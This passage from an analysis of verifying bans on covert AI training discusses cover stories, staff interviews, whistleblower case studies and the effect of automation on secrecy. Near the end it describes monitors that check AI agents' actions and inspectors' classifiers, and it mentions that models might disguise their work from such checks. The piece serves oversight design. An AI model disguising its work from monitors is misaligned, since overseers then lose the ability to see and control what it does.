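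The officials who sign the declaration can sincerely believe it when it is false. Scher describes a cheap measure in which five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way or planned. He expects it to be ineffective against a highly competent violator. It would be weak against a cover story even if nobody lied, because the owner could choose signers who believe the story. The statements would be more reliable if each covered only what the signer had seen, such as the number of servers that a technician maintains.

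### Borderline roles

The owner can deceive some network engineers, even though training produces about 100,000 times as much traffic between groups of chips as inference. Some inference services also move large intermediate results between servers, and an engineer who has worked only in office networks may accept that explanation. An engineer who has run an inference cluster would probably see through it within a week, so the owner would have to tell her about the training or hire someone less experienced.

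The answer also changes with the declared purpose. The next table shows this for five roles.

| Role | Chatbot service | Commercial cloud | Scientific computing | Permitted AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineers | For a time | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout |
| Network engineers | For a time | Throughout | Throughout | Throughout |
| Storage engineers | For a time | Throughout | For a time | For a time |
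| Cluster administrators | For a time | Throughout, under confidential computing | For a time | For a time |
| Finance staff | For a time | For a time | For a time | Throughout |

A commercial cloud is the best cover story for deceiving technical staff, but it works less well on finance staff, who need customers to bill. If the cover story is scientific computing, a storage engineer may wonder why nobody reads the results of a climate simulation. If it is small permitted runs, an administrator may notice that many of them continue the same job.

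Vendor field engineers work for the chipmaker or server maker and repair its equipment at customers' sites. If each chip failed once a year, the pessimistic rate in Google's simulation, 100,000 chips would need about 274 repairs a day, so these engineers would be on site constantly. They also see other customers' clusters, and one might notice that a chatbot company wants every failed server back within the hour, although its other servers can keep answering requests. However, their contracts usually forbid them to discuss customers, and a state could require the vendor to send state-vetted engineers.

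Finance and support staff show why comparing notes matters. Suppose that a support manager knows that the chatbot has 2 million daily users, which sounds impressive. A technician knows that the building has 100,000 accelerators, which sounds normal for a famous chatbot. If each user receives 10,000 tokens:

2 million users × 10,000 tokens = 20 billion tokens a day

20 billion ÷ 9.3 trillion ≈ 0.2%

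At the rate DeepSeek's service achieved, the cluster could produce a day's answers in about three minutes. Neither employee could work this out alone, and an owner can keep them in separate buildings. A site manager who receives both reports could, so the owner would probably choose a manager who knows about the covert training.

### Interviews about a person's own work

The main objection to cover stories is that unwitting staff can still expose them. Staff can't report a violation they don't know about, but Baker and colleagues point out that they may know facts inconsistent with the owner's declaration. The proposal to have employees use a jointly supervised computer to read the entries about their own work relies on this. The verifier also takes a hash of the files to confirm that the owner has made the same claims elsewhere.

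The verifier could instead ask the employee for information that ought to match the declaration. This seems the better way to begin, because someone who has just read the official figure may repeat it. Useful questions would be narrow ones that an honest employee can answer from memory:

- To a network engineer: how much traffic crosses the links between racks on an ordinary night?
- To a storage engineer: what are the largest files, and how often does the system write them?
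- To a support worker: how many people use the service, and what do they complain about?
- To a field engineer: how quickly does the owner want a broken server back?
- To a guard: which companies' employees visit most often?

None of the staff would have to accuse anyone or even understand why the question matters, because the verifier makes the comparisons that the owner has prevented them from making.

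How many interviews would it take? Suppose, with invented numbers, that 450 unwitting people work on the site and the service, and that 30 of them know a fact that contradicts the declaration. If the verifier interviews 40 people at random, the chance of missing all 30 is:

(420 ÷ 450)^40 ≈ 6%

People forget things, and an interviewer may not ask the right question. If only one in four of the 30 would mention the fact, each interview succeeds 1.7% of the time, and the chance of learning nothing rises to about 51%. Choosing people by role helps more than adding interviews. If the 30 work in a group of 60 network, storage, power and cluster staff, and the verifier interviews 40 members of that group:

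(1 − 0.5 × 0.25)^40 ≈ 0.5%

These sums assume that one employee's answers don't affect another's. An owner who prepares the whole staff for interviews could get many of them to leave out the same fact. After finding a mismatch, the verifier could question more people in that part of the organization, one of the options Baker and colleagues list for a focused investigation.

Scher notes one precedent for interviewing staff, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which explicitly gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's personnel. He adds that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. That would protect trade secrets, but an employee with doubts would be less likely to voice them in front of an official.

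Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to be able to speak privately with the verifier. An owner that films its offices and controls its employees' computers could block or alter their messages, even over encrypted connections. Baker and colleagues propose that the owner regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier secures. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that a long one doesn't reveal who reported something. Large employers such as Amazon's cloud division and the chipmaker TSMC, which have around 100,000 employees each, could not send everyone.

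Because the owner supplies the list of relevant employees, it could leave some out or send impostors. The verifier can check names against publications and social media, test whether people know what their role requires, and check whether the number of staff is normal. A list with no experienced network engineers would be strange for a cluster of this size. Using impostors also increases the number of people who know about the deception and could report it.

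Narrow questions protect the owner's secrets, and the parties can agree on them in advance. The owner can ask its staff afterward whether the verifier went beyond them. These conversations may also show the owner which part of the story the verifier doubts, so the verifier would benefit from including some questions whose answers it already knows.

### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

A whistleblower program depends on employees coming forward. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protections for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or other human intelligence. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what makes people report wrongdoing, using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Many of the results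 are ranges because the sources leave some details unclear.

At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had complete knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning they knew its general scope and nature. Unwitting staff at a covert cluster would not have that knowledge. The figure may mean that people who notice only an oddity rarely report it, which would favor the cluster's owner. It could also result from how Beri and Baker chose their cases, since all 30 whistleblowers succeeded in making a report and became well known. The sample would not include somebody who told a regulator about strange network traffic and heard nothing back.

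An owner who counts only the people working on a covert run will underestimate how many could report it. Only 20–33% of the whistleblowers were complicit, so at least two thirds knew about the wrongdoing without taking part in it. At a covert cluster, these people might include a site manager who compares two reports, or a researcher who recognizes her own method in a run she was never told about.

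Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organization, though at least 83% eventually told someone outside. At a covert cluster, an employee who takes her doubts to her manager alerts the owner. The manager can then reassure her, move her to another job or tell her the secret. A verifier would therefore want staff to know in advance that they can come to it first.

At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is fast for wrongdoing that typically lasted about three years, in the cases where it was ongoing and Beri and Baker knew its end date. But a training run might last only 150 days, so a report made eight months after the discovery could still expose the violation, though the owner would already have the model.

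Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. At least 87% had moral motives, and at least a third also held a grudge. Someone who believes that the cluster serves a chatbot has little moral reason to report it, but a grudge might lead an unhappy technician to report an oddity that a contented one would ignore.

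Two of the cases come close to that of unwitting staff. In 1997 Christoph Meili, a night guard at the Union Bank of Switzerland, found old bank records waiting for the shredder. The bank had not told him any secret, and he needed no financial training to see that something was wrong. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, did not work for Madoff and concluded from the returns that the business could not be real. US regulators failed to act on his warnings for years, so a verifier that receives a report of a technical contradiction needs staff who can understand it.

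Beri and Baker recommend an advice body to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. Unwitting staff would need it most, because many of them could say only that something doesn't fit. The service would also attract mistaken reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers, roughly one for every 530 tips. An office that invited reports of mere oddities could expect an even lower rate, and critics already consider the SEC's office understaffed.

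The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that it has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so rewards for reporting violations would need another source of funding. Scher suggests that asylum for whistleblowers and their families could also encourage reports.

### Why unwitting staff may report nothing

An owner can counter all this by telling each employee less. Baker and colleagues concede that enough compartmentalization and loyalty might let every accomplice lie successfully. Interviewing people about their own work exposes only false claims about that work. If the owner describes the technicians' and guards' jobs truthfully, those staff will confirm every entry they read. The false entries will concern work done only by staff who know about the deception.

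Interviews are less useful when staff have been deceived, but they can still expose a cover story. The owner's declaration has to give totals as well as job descriptions, and unwitting staff see some of the numbers behind those totals. For example, a technician could confirm that 100,000 accelerators are running, and a support worker could confirm that there are 2 million users. Each answer matches the declaration, but together they contradict it, because 2 million users are too few to account for that many accelerators. To prevent this, the owner would have to show one of them a false number or keep that person out of the interviews.

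Loyalty matters mostly among the staff who know about the covert training. A state can also threaten them with prison. But six of the 30 cases in Beri and Baker's sample came from intelligence organizations, whose vetting is about as thorough as any, and three involved the US National Security Agency. The sample can't show how many people in such agencies learned of wrongdoing and kept quiet, so it is evidence only that vetting sometimes fails.

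AI researchers have also criticized their employers in public. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives." He was criticizing publicly known work that no agreement banned. A covert project would try to recruit people who accept the risks, but it might struggle to find them. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, effort on it would fall to 1–10% of its previous level.

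The owner is best protected when nothing looks wrong to unwitting staff. The administrators who caught cryptocurrency miners investigated when they saw something odd, and a manager's explanation could have stopped them. Whistleblower programs do little about this, because an employee first has to become suspicious. Interviews don't depend on suspicion, so a verifier would probably learn more from routine questions to network engineers than from a hotline. The verifier could also teach cluster staff what large-scale AI training looks like in the systems they manage. Some people whom the owner could have deceived for months would then recognize it within days.

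### What automation does to the witting group

Training past frontier models required many people who understood the process. GPT-4 had 85 named core contributors (excluding Microsoft's staff), Llama 3 had 222 and Gemini had 712. AI systems may reduce the number of people needed. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, though no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

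In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It worked at AL3 or above on more than 90%, and at AL5 on none.

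The figures need caution because Anthropic is using its own model to grade that model's work. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that researchers sampled 20% of the company's activity each week in July, and that an agent based on Claude sorted it into about 15,000 tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that the evidence came from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of self-grading and the lack of a standard method.

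METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the same company with unusually broad access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

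The index measures shares of work, so it doesn't show how many people a project could do without. A rough calculation needs assumptions about time saved. Suppose that people spend a tenth of their former time on tasks that AI leads, half on those where it collaborates, and all of it on the rest:

0.26 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.45

A group of 85 would shrink to about 38. Both time savings are guesses, and a company may use the saved time for more research instead of cutting staff.

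A smaller group is easier to keep silent. If each member had a 1% chance of revealing the secret during the run, independently of the others, the chance that nobody did would be:

| People who know | Chance that all stay silent |
|---|---|
| 85 | 43% |
| 38 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |

A small group may do better than this, because the owner can choose its most loyal people. But each person would have more responsibility and know more, so the verifier would learn more from a single report.

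Baker and colleagues expect the people who build and maintain data centers to remain after automation, along with leaders of organizations and overseers of deployed AI, especially where rules require human oversight. The leaders would know about a covert run, but the owner can deceive many of the builders and maintainers throughout. Automation would remove the engineers and researchers in between, who understand enough to recognize training and are numerous enough that one of them might talk. It would therefore weaken whistleblowing more than interviews, because the remaining technicians could still describe the equipment they maintain.

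Replacing staff with AI agents would remove witnesses but create new evidence. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most. The company's monitors check every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those go to people. A covert project with similar monitoring would need loyal people to read the transcripts sent to them. Without monitoring, agents could make expensive mistakes that nobody sees. An owner that declares only a chatbot service would also have to explain why thousands of agents are writing training code.

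Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. An owner could have this behavior removed, but whoever removed it would know why. Scher expects that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a violator will need only compute. However, he thinks monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. At a declared cluster, inspectors could use classifiers to check what the agents are working on, though he warns that users or models might disguise the work.

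A verifier could also station its own people on site. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI companies may come to accept a similar arrangement, since Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR could state its main conclusions about risk despite redactions, but readers could not see most of the evidence behind them. Inspectors under an agreement would need the right to show the other parties enough evidence to support an accusation.
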